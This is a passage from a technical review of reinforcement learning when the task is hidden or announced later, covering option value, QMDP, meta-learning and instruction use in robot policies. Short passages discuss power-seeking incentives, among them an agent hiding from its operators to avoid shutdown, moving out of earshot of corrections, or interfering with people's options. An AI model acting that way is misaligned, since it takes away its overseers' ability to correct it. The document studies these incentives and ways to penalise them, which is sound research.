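and discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. The discount is steeper because any later step of the prefix policy may never happen. The result also makes the problem much easier to solve. Finding the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-hard in general, which almost certainly rules out an efficient method for every case, while efficient methods exist for MDPs.

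Dividing $R'$ by $1-p$ puts a weight of $p/(1-p)$ on average optimal value, which is the odds of disclosure at each step. The weight is 1/9 at $p = 0.1$ and 1 at $p = 0.5$. But average optimal value counts a whole future's reward and $\bar r$ only one step's, so small odds can be enough to keep the robot waiting. In the four-room house with $\gamma = 0.9$, $R'$ takes these values:

| Position | $p = 0.02$ | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ |
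|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 4.50 |
| Shelf | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 2.20 |
| Any one room | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1.38 |

The robot can stay in any of these positions indefinitely, so it should choose the one with the highest $R'$. It should go to the shelf when the chance of disclosure is 5% per step and wait in the hall when it is 10%. The two are equally good when

$$p = \frac{0.4}{0.6}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma},$$

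where 0.4 is the reward from the compromise and 0.6 is the value of knowing the task. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is about 0.074, or an average delay of 13.5 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is about 0.0067, or an average delay of nearly 150 steps. A better compromise raises the threshold and a more patient robot lowers it.

The same robot wouldn't wait beyond step 8 if it knew the announcement date, but it tolerates an average delay of 13 steps when the date is random. Discounting explains the difference, because an early announcement is worth much more than one at the average date, while a very late one is worth only a little less. Uncertainty about the date therefore makes waiting more attractive for a given average delay.

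Because the disclosure date is memoryless, a robot that is right to wait at first is also right to keep waiting until the task is disclosed. This depends on the robot knowing $p$. If it were unsure of $p$, a long wait without disclosure would be evidence that $p$ is low, and the robot might eventually stop waiting and use the shelf.

### Preparing for the next task

Planners for household robots already use the average optimal value, written as a cost. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) considers a robot that has no task yet and rearranges its surroundings to minimize the expected cost of whatever task comes next, which the paper calls preparation. The objective excludes the cost of rearranging, so it amounts to the second term of $R'$ alone.

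*Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) adds the cost of the current task. In one example, a cleaning robot must clear a dirty bowl from a table. The quickest plan is to leave the bowl on a counter, but there it blocks the other robots, and a cook or server that later needs a clean bowl has to call the cleaner back. The better plan is to wash the bowl now and leave it by the sink. The planner generates several ways to finish the current task and picks the one with the lowest sum of present cost and estimated cost of each robot's next task.

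In simulations with long sequences of tasks, it reduced total cost by 10.4% in a two-robot home and 20.5% in a three-robot restaurant, compared with a planner that treated each task in isolation. Compared with a planner that considered only the acting robot's own next task, the reductions were 4.5% and 6.7%.

These savings come from planning for unknown future tasks, but they don't measure option value separately. A clean bowl is useful for several tasks, so the cook would want one even with a fully known schedule. The planner was also designed to plan this way, so the experiment doesn't test whether training on hidden tasks would produce the same behaviour.

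*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar approach to stop agents from doing needless damage. The agent has a known current task, which may end at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. An unknown task then begins, with the world as the agent left it. Each possible future task is to reach one particular state, and the agent gets an extra reward proportional to its average optimal value over these tasks. If it breaks a vase, it loses the extra reward for every future task that involves the vase. Turner and colleagues describe this as roughly a special case of Theorem 2.9. One difference is that Krakovna and colleagues tune the weight on future tasks by hand, choosing the largest that still lets the agent finish its current task.

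They also found a flaw in the approach, which they call an *interference incentive*. If a person is eating some food, the agent has a reason to take it away, because future tasks that involve the food will soon be impossible. Similarly, if someone locks the study at six, the robot in the hall has a reason to wedge the study door open before the announcement. This would be justified under Theorem 2.9, because $\bar V$ includes every option the robot can preserve, no matter who would have closed it.

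Their remedy compares the agent with a copy that follows a default policy, such as doing nothing. The agent gets credit for a future task only up to what the copy could have achieved. The robot then gains nothing by wedging the door, because the study would have been locked anyway. They prove that this removes the interference incentive when the outcome of each action is certain. In small simulated worlds, adding this correction stopped the agent from interfering. The corrected agent also avoided side effects that an agent rewarded only for reversibility caused, because that reward gives no guidance once the task requires something irreversible.

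Turner and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that an agent maximising its own POWER might prevent people from correcting it. Their theorems can't show this happening because they assume that the announcement comes whatever the agent does, so they don't cover a robot that could move out of earshot.

### A test in two small worlds

Turner and colleagues also checked whether their formula gives high scores to an agent that already seems cautious. They took the agent from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which introduced *attainable utility preservation*. This method penalises an agent at each step for changing how well it could pursue a set of randomly generated rewards, compared with doing nothing. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because otherwise an agent that foresaw being shut down would not be penalised for hiding from its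 operators.

The experiment compared this agent with a plain one that followed the best policy for the stated reward. Both had to reach a goal square in a small grid. In Options, an agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner. In Damage, it could bump into a person who paced back and forth. At step 10, an announcement replaced the stated reward with a new one. Turner and colleagues drew 1,000 new rewards, none of which either agent had seen, each assigning every state a random number between 0 and 1. The score was the return on the new reward over the first ten steps plus the best return still achievable from the state the agent had reached, with $\gamma = 0.996$.

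| World | Draws where the penalised agent scored higher | Mean difference | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 780 of 1,000 | 15.59 | 10.27 |
| Damage | 493 of 1,000 | 1.22 | −0.03 |

At this discount, the highest possible score is 250, so the mean difference in Options is about 6% of the maximum. The first ten steps make up about 4% of the total weight, so the test is almost entirely a comparison of the two agents' positions at step 10, averaged over random rewards. This is close to a comparison of POWER.

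The result in Options matches the theory's prediction, because a crate stuck in a corner makes many states permanently unreachable. In Damage, the penalised agent did no better than chance, except in a minority of draws where it gained a lot. Turner and colleagues were unsure why the two worlds differed.

Bumping into the person may close off few options under random rewards. In *Conservative Agency*, contact removes the person from the world. If the same was true here, an agent that had avoided the person could still bump into them after step 10 if the new reward favoured that, and would lose only a few steps by waiting. Avoiding the person would bring a large gain only on draws where the best states included the person. The median gain would then be slightly below zero, with a long tail of large gains. Random rewards don't reflect the human judgment that harming someone is a serious loss.

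Results on two hand-written rewards support this reading. One gave 1 for being at the goal and −2 for the side effect, and the other was its negative. The penalised agent scored higher on the first reward by 472 in Options and 495 in Damage, and lower on the second by only 2 and 20 respectively. So it did far better when the side effect was bad, and could still cause the side effect when the new reward favoured it.

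Neither agent in the experiment trained with a hidden task or a delayed announcement, so the experiment doesn't show that uncertainty about the task teaches an agent to keep its options open. One agent was cautious because its designers had penalised changes in its abilities, but it isn't clear which part of the penalty was responsible. Turner and colleagues also tried a version without the absolute value, which as written penalises gains in ability and rewards losses, and it produced the same prefix policies.

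Both worlds were also small enough to solve exactly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that the penalty also preserved options in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, but those worlds are too big for the solvers that computed the scores here.

### Acting as if disclosure were one step away

Setting $p = 1$ in the equation for $W$ means that the robot will certainly hear its task after its next move. The hidden future then drops out, and the robot should choose the action that maximises

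$$\sum_w b(w)\, Q^*_w(s,a), \qquad\text{where}\qquad Q^*_w(s,a) = r_w(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_w(s')\big].$$

$Q^*_w(s,a)$ is the best return on task $w$ if the robot starts with action $a$, and $b(w)$ is the probability it assigns to that task. This is the QMDP rule, an approximation for partially observable problems that goes back to *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). Designers use it because solving each task as if it were known and then averaging the results takes little computation. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes the rule as treating all partial observability as disappearing after a single step. The rule applies this assumption again at every step, even if the task is never announced.

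To see the effect, put the robot back in the hall with $\gamma = 0.9$ and give it a bell. Ringing it costs 0.1 and tells the robot its task before its next move. The QMDP rule assigns these values:

| Action | QMDP value |
|---|---|
| Wait in the hall | 8.1 |
| Ring the bell | 8.0 |
| Go to the shelf | 3.6 |
| Enter a room at random | 2.25 |

The rule selects waiting. Under its assumption that the robot will know its task after the next step, the bell's answer adds no value, so ringing is worth the same as waiting minus the fee. Waiting is correct if an announcement really is one step away. If none ever comes, the robot repeats the same calculation at every step, stays in the hall forever and earns nothing, when ringing would have earned 8.0 and even the shelf would have earned 3.6. A QMDP robot therefore keeps its options open whether or not it will ever be able to use them.

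The rule also overestimates what the robot can achieve. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that the QMDP value is at least the true optimum and at most a cruder estimate that treats the task as already known. In the hall with no announcement coming, the true optimum is 8.0 (ringing the bell), but QMDP gives 8.1 and the cruder estimate gives 9, because both are calculated as if the robot had information it doesn't have.

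The same work notes that in some problems QMDP does select investigative actions, even though a robot that knew the hidden state would never choose them. Suppose that standing still in the hall carried a penalty of 0.2. Waiting would then be worth 7.9, and the robot would ring the bell because that was the way to get through the step with the smallest penalty. The rule never accepts a larger penalty in exchange for information. If two actions differ only in their penalty and in what they reveal, it takes the one with the smaller penalty. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls any reduction in uncertainty under QMDP "merely incidental".

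A network trained with task labels to estimate $Q^*_w(s,a)$ for each task becomes a QMDP controller if someone averages its estimates across tasks whenever the label is missing. Such a controller would wait in the hall without ever having been rewarded for waiting. An experimenter who removed the prospect of disclosure to separate compromise from keeping options open would mistake its behavior for compromise. The controller would keep choosing the hall, as a compromising policy keeps choosing the shelf, because its calculation ignores whether disclosure will come.

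## What policies learn when the task is hidden during training

Unlike a QMDP controller, a policy trained directly on hidden tasks learns whatever behavior the learning algorithm reinforces. That behavior is optimal only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training finds it. On small problems where researchers can compute the optimum, networks with memory come very close to it. Policies that lack memory, or that learned as if their task were known, behave quite differently.

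### Why hiding the task favours the best policy

A *Bayes-optimal* policy earns the highest average return possible given the task distribution and the available observations. *Memory-based meta-learning* is a way to train such policies. The trainer draws a task, lets a network with memory act for an episode without telling it which task was drawn, then clears the memory and draws another task. The network's weights change slowly across episodes, while its memory changes quickly within each one. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this procedure pushes the network towards Bayes-optimal behaviour.

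Take all the training episodes in which the robot has had the same history $h$ so far. The true task varies among them, and on average the share with task $w$ is exactly the belief $b_h(w)$ that Bayes' rule would give. (The robot's own actions don't disturb this, because it chose them without seeing the task.) The average return after action $a$ is therefore

$$\sum_w b_h(w)\, Q_w(h,a),$$

where $Q_w(h,a)$ is what the robot goes on to earn on task $w$. The network receives the same input in all these episodes, so an update that raises its average score also raises its expected return under the correct belief. The training algorithm never has to calculate that belief.

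The formula looks like the QMDP rule, but its returns come from how the robot itself acts later, while it still can't see the task. Ringing the bell in the hall improves how it acts later, so training can reward the ringing, whereas the QMDP rule assigns no value to this improvement.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the best forecast after $t$ tosses with $n$ heads gives heads a probability of $(n+1)/(t+2)$, so a forecaster needs to remember only the counts $n$ and $t$. They trained a small recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next, on sequences of ten tosses. Its internal states formed a grid much like the grid of possible counts, although they had not explicitly trained it to count.

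Hiding the task has this effect only if the network learns from its own return. Ortega and colleagues also describe a network that learns to predict the actions of experts who know the task. It ends up doing *Thompson sampling*, which means drawing a task at random from its belief and acting as if that task were the true one. In the four-room house, each expert would walk straight to the right room, so the network would learn to enter each room a quarter of the time and earn 0.25. It would never learn to use the hall, because no expert goes there.

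The belief a policy learns in training also reflects how often the trainer drew each task, which may differ from how often each task comes up in use. If the trainer chose the kitchen in 95% of episodes, the best policy for training would go straight to the kitchen. Ortega and colleagues note that a trainer can make a policy sensitive to risk by changing these frequencies according to how well the policy performs. Corrado and colleagues' adaptive sampling is similar, so it may also change when a policy keeps its options open.

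The argument assumes that training reaches the optimum, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". Whether it does depends on the network, its memory capacity, the optimiser and the tasks. In the coin example, many histories lead to the same two counts, but in the worst case every history requires a different response, and the number of histories grows exponentially with episode length.

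### Trained networks compared with the optimum

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested the theory on 14 families of tasks with known optimal solutions. In the ten prediction families, the trainer drew a hidden parameter, such as the bias of a coin, at the start of each episode. The network then made 20 forecasts, seeing the outcome after each one. The other four families were two-armed bandits, in which the network chose between two levers with unknown payoffs for 20 steps.

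They trained ten networks on each family of tasks and compared them with the optimal agent over 500 episodes. On the prediction tasks, they measured how far the networks' forecasts diverged from the optimal agent's. On the bandits, they compared rewards, because several policies can be equally good. By these measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents. The ten networks behaved differently early in training but converged on the same behaviour, and they continued to do well when episodes ran to 30 steps.

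Mikulik and colleagues also asked whether the networks reached these decisions in the same way as the optimal agents. They gave both the same history and fitted a function to translate one's internal state into the other's. Replacing a trained network's state with its translation into the optimal agent's state had almost no effect on the output. The reverse translation was less accurate, probably because the networks stored unnecessary information. For example, the optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may be in two different states.

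In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks often matched the optimal agent's about as well as those of trained networks did, so the structural evidence from those tasks is weak, though the behavioural result is unaffected. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network keeps a distinct trace of almost every history, from which a fitted function can recover the counts.

Memory was essential. Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks that saw only a window of recent steps, and short windows severely reduced performance. On some tasks, a window as long as the episode restored almost all of the lost performance, but on others performance levelled off below that of the recurrent networks.

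A good bandit policy sometimes pulls a lever partly to learn what reward it gives. But both levers remain available throughout, so no choice rules out a later one and there is no option value to protect. The results show that training on hidden tasks can produce the right balance between collecting reward and gathering information. The four-room house is a simpler problem than these bandits, so a similar network would very probably learn to use the hall, but this is a prediction from the theory.

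### Policies without memory

A policy can sometimes keep options open without memory. If the robot can still hear the announcement when it chooses a room, a policy that responds only to the current observation can take it to the hall and then to the right room. Memory matters when the evidence is in the past, such as which rooms the robot has already tried.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* works out which policy lets a robot succeed in as few attempts as possible when it keeps trying but can't remember its failures. Suppose the toolbox belongs in the kitchen with probability 0.64, in the study or the bedroom with probability 0.16 each, and in the attic with probability 0.04. After each wrong delivery, someone puts the robot back in the yard with the toolbox.

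If the robot chooses room $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, it needs $1/\pi_i$ attempts on average when that room is the right one. With $p_i$ as the probability that room $i$ is right, the overall average is

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Increasing $\pi_i$ reduces this sum at a rate of $p_i/\pi_i^2$. At the optimum this rate is the same for every room, since otherwise the robot could reduce the sum further by moving probability from one room to another. The best $\pi_i$ is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. The square roots are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the robot should choose the kitchen 44% of the time, the study and the bedroom 22% each, and the attic 11%.

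| Rule | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Always choose the kitchen | infinite |
| Choose every room equally often | 4 |
| Match the probabilities | 4 |
| Use the square roots | 3.24 |
| Remember failures and try the likeliest remaining room | 1.6 |

Always choosing the kitchen is the best rule for a single attempt, but here it never succeeds in 36% of cases. Matching the probabilities is no better than choosing rooms uniformly, because it tries the attic too rarely when the attic is right. The square-root rule is the best compromise between the two. A robot that remembers its failures needs fewer than half as many attempts and has no reason to randomise.

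The robot is hedging by randomising, not keeping its options open. Every attempt starts from the same yard with every room within reach, so a wrong choice leaves every room available on the next attempt. The robot also has no announcement to wait for.

The work connects this rule to *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, which adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour to the ordinary reward. If the reward for choosing room $i$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_i$, the best policy with this bonus is the square-root rule. This may help explain why entropy bonuses work well when the goal is uncertain. But with an arbitrary reward, the bonus gives the right amount of randomness for some distribution of hidden goals, which may not be the one the robot faces.

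### When training makes the task look known

A designer may believe that a policy can see everything it needs, even though the policy has too little training data to interpret what it sees. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can read a hand-drawn map or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. It can learn to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But it may misread the maps of new zoos, and if it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, looking through the windows is the better strategy there, though it was never the best one in training.

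Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as an *epistemic POMDP*. The training data are consistent with several decision processes, which differ in new situations. One of these processes holds for the whole episode, but the policy can't observe which, so it faces something like a hidden task. If the designer starts with the right prior, a policy's average return over these processes equals its expected return in new situations.

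One experiment demonstrated the problem with images of clothing in ten categories. The policy had to guess the category of an image, lost 1 point for each wrong guess, and saw the same image again until it guessed correctly or had made 20 guesses. DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, trained the policy on 10,000 images. On new images, the policy either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until it reached the limit.

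Two simple alternatives matched the trained policy's performance in training and did better on new images. One followed the trained policy for the first guess and then guessed at random. The other used a classifier to work by elimination, starting with the most likely category and never repeating a guess. If the first guess were wrong for one new image in ten, for example, repeating it would lead to an average of 2 wrong guesses per image. Elimination makes at most nine wrong guesses on any image, so its average would be at most 0.9.

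Elimination is the Bayes-optimal strategy here, and Ghosh and colleagues also show that the best policy without memory follows the square-root rule when later mistakes count as much as early ones. DQN learned neither strategy. In training, each image identified its category, so a policy that had learned the images never needed a second guess. Training therefore never rewarded hedging, so uncertainty after training was not enough to make DQN hedge.

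Another of their constructions has two equally likely tasks. Staying put gives a reward of 0 on both. One switch gives 1 on the first task and −2 on the second, and the other switch does the reverse. Either switch averages −0.5, so the best policy without memory always stays put, which is a compromise like the shelf and is never the best action on either task. A policy that remembered its rewards could do better by trying a switch once, learning the task from the result and getting 1 at every later step.

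Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere isn't a reliable remedy. Ghosh and colleagues describe a branching path with a left or right turn at each level, where the goal is at either the far left or the far right. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the first turn, then keeps turning the same way, and reaches the goal half the time. With ten levels, a policy that turns at random every time reaches it on average once in 1,024 attempts.

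Their practical method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels. Each policy earns reward on its own sample and is penalised for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, then rescales these to add up to 1. An action therefore keeps a meaningful probability even if only one policy makes it likely.

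LEEP was tested on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. After training on 200 levels, it scored higher on new levels than PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO got worse on new levels during training and ended up below its random starting policy, while LEEP did not. Four policies trained without a penalty for disagreement did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so the gain didn't come only from having several policies. But we can't tell from the scores which kind of hedging LEEP learned, if any, and four policies can only roughly represent all the possibilities consistent with the training data.

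### How much training hidden tasks can require

The bandit networks learned within a practical amount of training, but some hidden-task problems need far more. Kwon and colleagues prove that, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $M$ possible tasks, there are problems where any learner needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{SA}{M}\right)^{M}$$

episodes to come within $\epsilon$ of the best average return. With 100 combinations of state and action, the term in brackets raised to the power $M$ is 2,500 for two tasks, 3.2 million for five and 10 billion for ten.

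The problem behind this bound works like a combination lock. One sequence of $M$ actions earns a reward of 1, and only under one of the tasks. Every other attempt earns nothing, so the learner can't tell whether it was nearly right or which task it was facing, and it can't work toward the solution gradually.

The difficulty largely disappears if the learner finds out the task when the episode ends. The policy still has to act without knowing the task, but the learner can file each episode under the right one and build a separate model for each. Kwon and colleagues give an algorithm whose total shortfall then grows roughly with $HS\sqrt{MAN}$, where $H$ is the length of an episode and $N$ the total number of actions taken. The number of tasks now enters only through a square root. (The algorithm still needs a way of planning with the models it has built, which can be hard in itself.)

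Option value depends on whether the task is disclosed. The exponential bound applies only to a learner that never receives the task's identity. If the robot is given its task during every episode, the learner has that information by the end, so the bound doesn't apply. Even when the robot is never given its task, the designer often has a record of it, as Humplik and colleagues pointed out.

Learning can also be efficient when the learner is never told the task, if the tasks look different enough. Kwon and colleagues assume that every action in every state produces noticeably different results under different tasks, and that the learner starts with a fairly good model. Tasks that differ only in a rare reward don't meet the first condition, because most steps look the same under all of them. In a simulation with seven tasks, their algorithm reached the best policy when it was told the task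 after each episode. When it had to infer the task from a poor starting model, it settled on a worse policy. The simulation used the QMDP rule for planning, so it doesn't test how well the algorithm learns to seek information.

Kwon and colleagues' bound is for the worst case. Mikulik and colleagues' bandits had infinitely many possible payoffs, yet their networks learned to play almost optimally because every pull of a lever gave some evidence. The bound also allows tasks to differ in how the world responds to actions, so it doesn't settle how hard learning is when only the reward is hidden.

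### Recent agents and what researchers measure

Researchers now train agents on much larger hidden-task problems, often with Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door or moving an object. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent several consecutive episodes on the same hidden task. One part of the agent's memory updates at every step, and another stores a summary of each finished episode. The agent succeeded more than half the time on kinds of task that were not in its training. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, it explored new areas from one episode to the next and repeated fewer of its earlier routes.

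*MATE* (Hwang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler memory. Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence from each step, so the order of the steps doesn't affect the agent's belief about the task. The agent therefore encodes each step separately and adds up the results. On ten Meta-World tasks without task descriptions, it earned higher returns than agents with standard recurrent or transformer memories.

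They also used a maze in which the agent must collect information about the goal at a particular place and remember it along a corridor of up to 600 steps. Their agent was the most consistent across corridor lengths. The maze tests information-seeking and memory, but the agent never has to decide whether to give up an option early, because it chooses a side only at the far end of the corridor.

Neither these studies nor the earlier experiments by Mikulik, Ghosh and Kwon and their colleagues measure whether a policy keeps its options open. Najar and colleagues mainly report returns and success rates, and Hwang and colleagues report returns. A policy that keeps its options open can have a high success rate, but so can one that identifies its task quickly or undoes its mistakes.

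Even a clear preference for places like the hall could come from the use of entropy in training rather than from uncertainty about the task. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022) describes a learning method that takes entropy into account and so favours states from which many good outcomes are possible, even when the task is known. If one route leads up to the goal and 99 equally good routes lead down to it, the resulting policy goes down 99 times as often as up. Entropy bonuses are common. Mikulik and colleagues used a small one for their bandits, and so did Ghosh and colleagues for both PPO and LEEP.

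Researchers could test this directly by training copies of the same network in the four-room house, all with the same entropy bonus or all without one. One group would receive its task at the start, another after the first step, and a third never. If training finds the best policy, the first group should go straight to the right room, the second to the hall, and the third to the shelf. If all three went to the hall, uncertainty about the task would not explain why.

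## What changes when a label, an instruction or the scene identifies the task

A robot that is told "kitchen" before it moves should go straight to the kitchen, because the detour through the hall lowers its score by 0.1 with no benefit. Training can teach it this because a label changes which episodes determine an action's score.

Let $x$ stand for whatever the policy's input contains about the task at the start of an episode, and $\pi_x$ for how the policy behaves after receiving $x$. Grouping the episodes by $x$ gives

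$$J(\pi) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_w p(w \mid x)\, J_w(\pi_x).$$

If each input goes with exactly one task, the inner sum has a single term and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_w p(w)\, J_w(\pi_w).$$

The policy can now behave differently for each task, so a flexible enough network can improve each task's return separately. In episodes labelled "kitchen", going through the hall lowers the return from 1 to 0.9, and keeping the study within reach has no benefit. Going through the hall in those episodes also doesn't raise the return in episodes labelled "study", because the policy chooses its first move separately there.

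The task distribution also stops affecting the best behaviour. If someone wants the toolbox in the attic only once in a hundred episodes, a labelled policy should still go straight to the attic when its label is "attic". An unlabelled policy that had to choose where to go immediately would have almost no reason to go there.

The objective splits by input, so it splits by task only when every input identifies a task. Suppose the trainer leaves the label blank in one episode in ten and, in those episodes, announces the room after the first step. The blank label is another value of $x$, and the inner sum for that value still covers all four rooms. The best policy then goes straight to the right room when it has a label and goes to the hall when the label is blank.

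### What still links the tasks

Real networks use the same weights for every label, so an update for one task can change behaviour on another. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) describe two common responses. One changes the updates. When two tasks push the weights in conflicting directions, PCGrad uses a projection to reduce the conflict. The other changes the network, for example by giving each task some parameters of its own alongside the shared ones.

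Tasks can interfere severely with one another even when a label identifies each one. In *Meta-World*, Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) trained single policies on 10 and on 50 kinds of simulated robot-arm task, with a one-hot label for each kind. Their best results were 68.3% success on 10 and 38.5% on 50, although ordinary single-task training could solve each kind. Rewards on different scales can add to the difficulty, though Yu and colleagues had already put their tasks' rewards on similar scales. McLean and colleagues found that replacing an old set of reward functions with a newer one that kept returns on similar scales across tasks raised one method's success from 71.4% to 84.9% on 10 kinds of task and from 60.6% to 65.8% on 50. Corrado and colleagues also link interference to limited network capacity and to giving every task the same amount of training data, which leaves too little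 for the hard ones.

This could lead a policy to visit the hall even when the label is clear and the visit isn't worthwhile. Suppose a share $b$ of episodes have a blank label, and the network is so limited that it must either always use the hall or never use it. Always using it earns 0.9. Never using it earns 1 with a label and 0.4 (from the shelf) without one, or $1 - 0.6b$ on average. Always using the hall therefore earns more when more than one episode in six lacks a label, even though the robot makes a pointless detour in every labelled episode.

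A network could also fail to tell two labels apart. If it confused "kitchen" with "study", it would not know which of the two rooms to go to, just as if the task were hidden. Guessing would earn 0.5, and going to the hall would earn 0.9 if the later announcement were easier to understand than the label. If the announcement used the same two words, going to the hall would not help.

### Four ways to identify a task

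A task index, such as a one-hot code, only distinguishes the tasks in a fixed list. It doesn't describe what a task involves or how it resembles another, and a new task has no index. An index can also be incomplete. In Meta-World, "push" names a kind of task, but the reward also depends on where the object should end up, so a policy given this label still needs the goal position.

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) give the policy the goal itself, $g$, along with the current state. The goal stays fixed for the episode. A test $f_g(s)$ determines whether state $s$ meets the goal, and the reward is 0 when it does and −1 for every step on which it doesn't.

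A goal can leave details unspecified without creating a hidden task. If the state is a position $(x, y)$ and the goal fixes only $x$, every value of $y$ earns the same reward, so the policy needs no further information about the task. The task is uncertain only if an omitted detail affects the reward. For example, the goal of putting a toolbox "in the study" is incomplete if the owner will give the robot a lower reward for leaving it on the desk.

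Goal inputs also let a policy use experience from one task to learn another. Andrychowicz and colleagues replay each episode as if the robot had been pursuing a different goal, such as the one it reached by accident. This works because changing the goal doesn't change how the world responds to the robot's actions. In one test, the policy had to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. It could handle strings of 50 bits with this kind of replay, but only 13 without it. But the method doesn't reward keeping options open. When a robot sent to the study ends up in the kitchen, the replayed episode teaches it what to do when its goal is the kitchen.

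A written instruction could in principle do more than a label, because words can describe tasks that the policy has never practised. Many current robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these models treat instructions only as task identifiers. It cites tests on a modified version of LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Two well-known models, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded when the instruction named a different object in the same scene. They also never succeeded when the instruction stayed the same and the objects swapped places, so part of the problem is that they had memorised movements.

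The scene can identify the task without a label, as when a household asks for the dishes to be washed only if the kitchen is dirty. This relies on a pattern in the training data that may not hold elsewhere. A scene that identifies the task can also undermine an experiment. Yu and colleagues warn that if camera images reveal the task, a policy meant to learn by trial and error will memorise the training tasks instead.

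In Meta-World, the MT10 track usually gives the policy a one-hot task label, while the ML10 track withholds the task's identity, so the policy has to work it out from experience. The tracks also differ in their learning algorithms, in whether objects and goals move around, and in whether the final test uses new tasks, so comparing their scores doesn't measure the value of the label. The best method on ML10 reached 86.9% on its training tasks, against 68.3% for the best on MT10, even though removing the label alone could not raise the best achievable score.

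### Removing the instruction

A cleaner comparison is to train the same policy with and without its instruction. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, using a small robot policy (48.9 million parameters) trained to imitate demonstrations. In the version without language, a learned constant replaced the instruction.

LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, which includes a bowl, a wine bottle and a stove, and only the instruction distinguishes them. Removing the instruction cut the success rate on this suite from 95.8% to 9.2%. On the other three suites, where the scene does much more to identify the task, the rate fell by at most 11.2 percentage points.

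On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks in which each scene identifies its task, removing the instruction raised success from 75.78% to 78.50% in clean scenes and from 73.36% to 76.06% in randomised ones. Chen and colleagues trained with only one random seed, so gains of under three points could be due to chance in training, but the results do show that the policy barely needed the instruction.

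A small classifier was trained to identify the task from the policy's internal representation of the first camera frame. Without language, it was right 8.6% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, where random guessing would give 10%, and more than 99.9% of the time on RoboTwin.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, found the same pattern with a much larger model:

| LIBERO suite | With instruction | Without instruction |
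|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

On 24 tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, the model succeeded 44.6% of the time without instructions and 47.8% with them. But scene cues did not carry over to unfamiliar surroundings. A version trained without language on real-world robot data fitted that data fairly well, yet almost never succeeded in simulated scenes that looked different.

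### How much an instruction can matter

These results follow a simple bound. Let $v$ be what the policy sees, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action in the demonstrations. The *entropy* $H(\ell \mid v)$ measures how unpredictable the instruction remains after seeing the scene. It is zero when the scene settles the instruction, and about 3.3 bits when ten instructions are equally likely. The *conditional mutual information* $I(\ell; a \mid v)$ measures how strongly actions depend on the instruction once we know the scene. Lian and colleagues write it as

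$$I(\ell; a \mid v) = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v, a) \;\le\; H(\ell \mid v).$$

Once the scene is known, the mutual information between the instruction and the demonstrated actions is the entropy of the instruction minus the entropy that remains after the actions are also known. The remaining entropy can't be negative, so the mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the instruction given the scene. If a scene comes with one instruction 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, the limit is about 0.29 bits.

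The limit may be far off. When two wordings of the same request are equally likely, the choice between them adds one bit of entropy without affecting any action. Similarly, knowing the task can have zero value even while the task is uncertain.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, work out what this means for imitation. The training loss measures how badly a policy predicts the demonstrator's actions, and its lowest possible value is $H(a \mid v, \ell)$ with the instruction and $H(a \mid v)$ without it. The difference between the two is the same mutual information, so if $H(\ell \mid v)$ is at most $\epsilon$,

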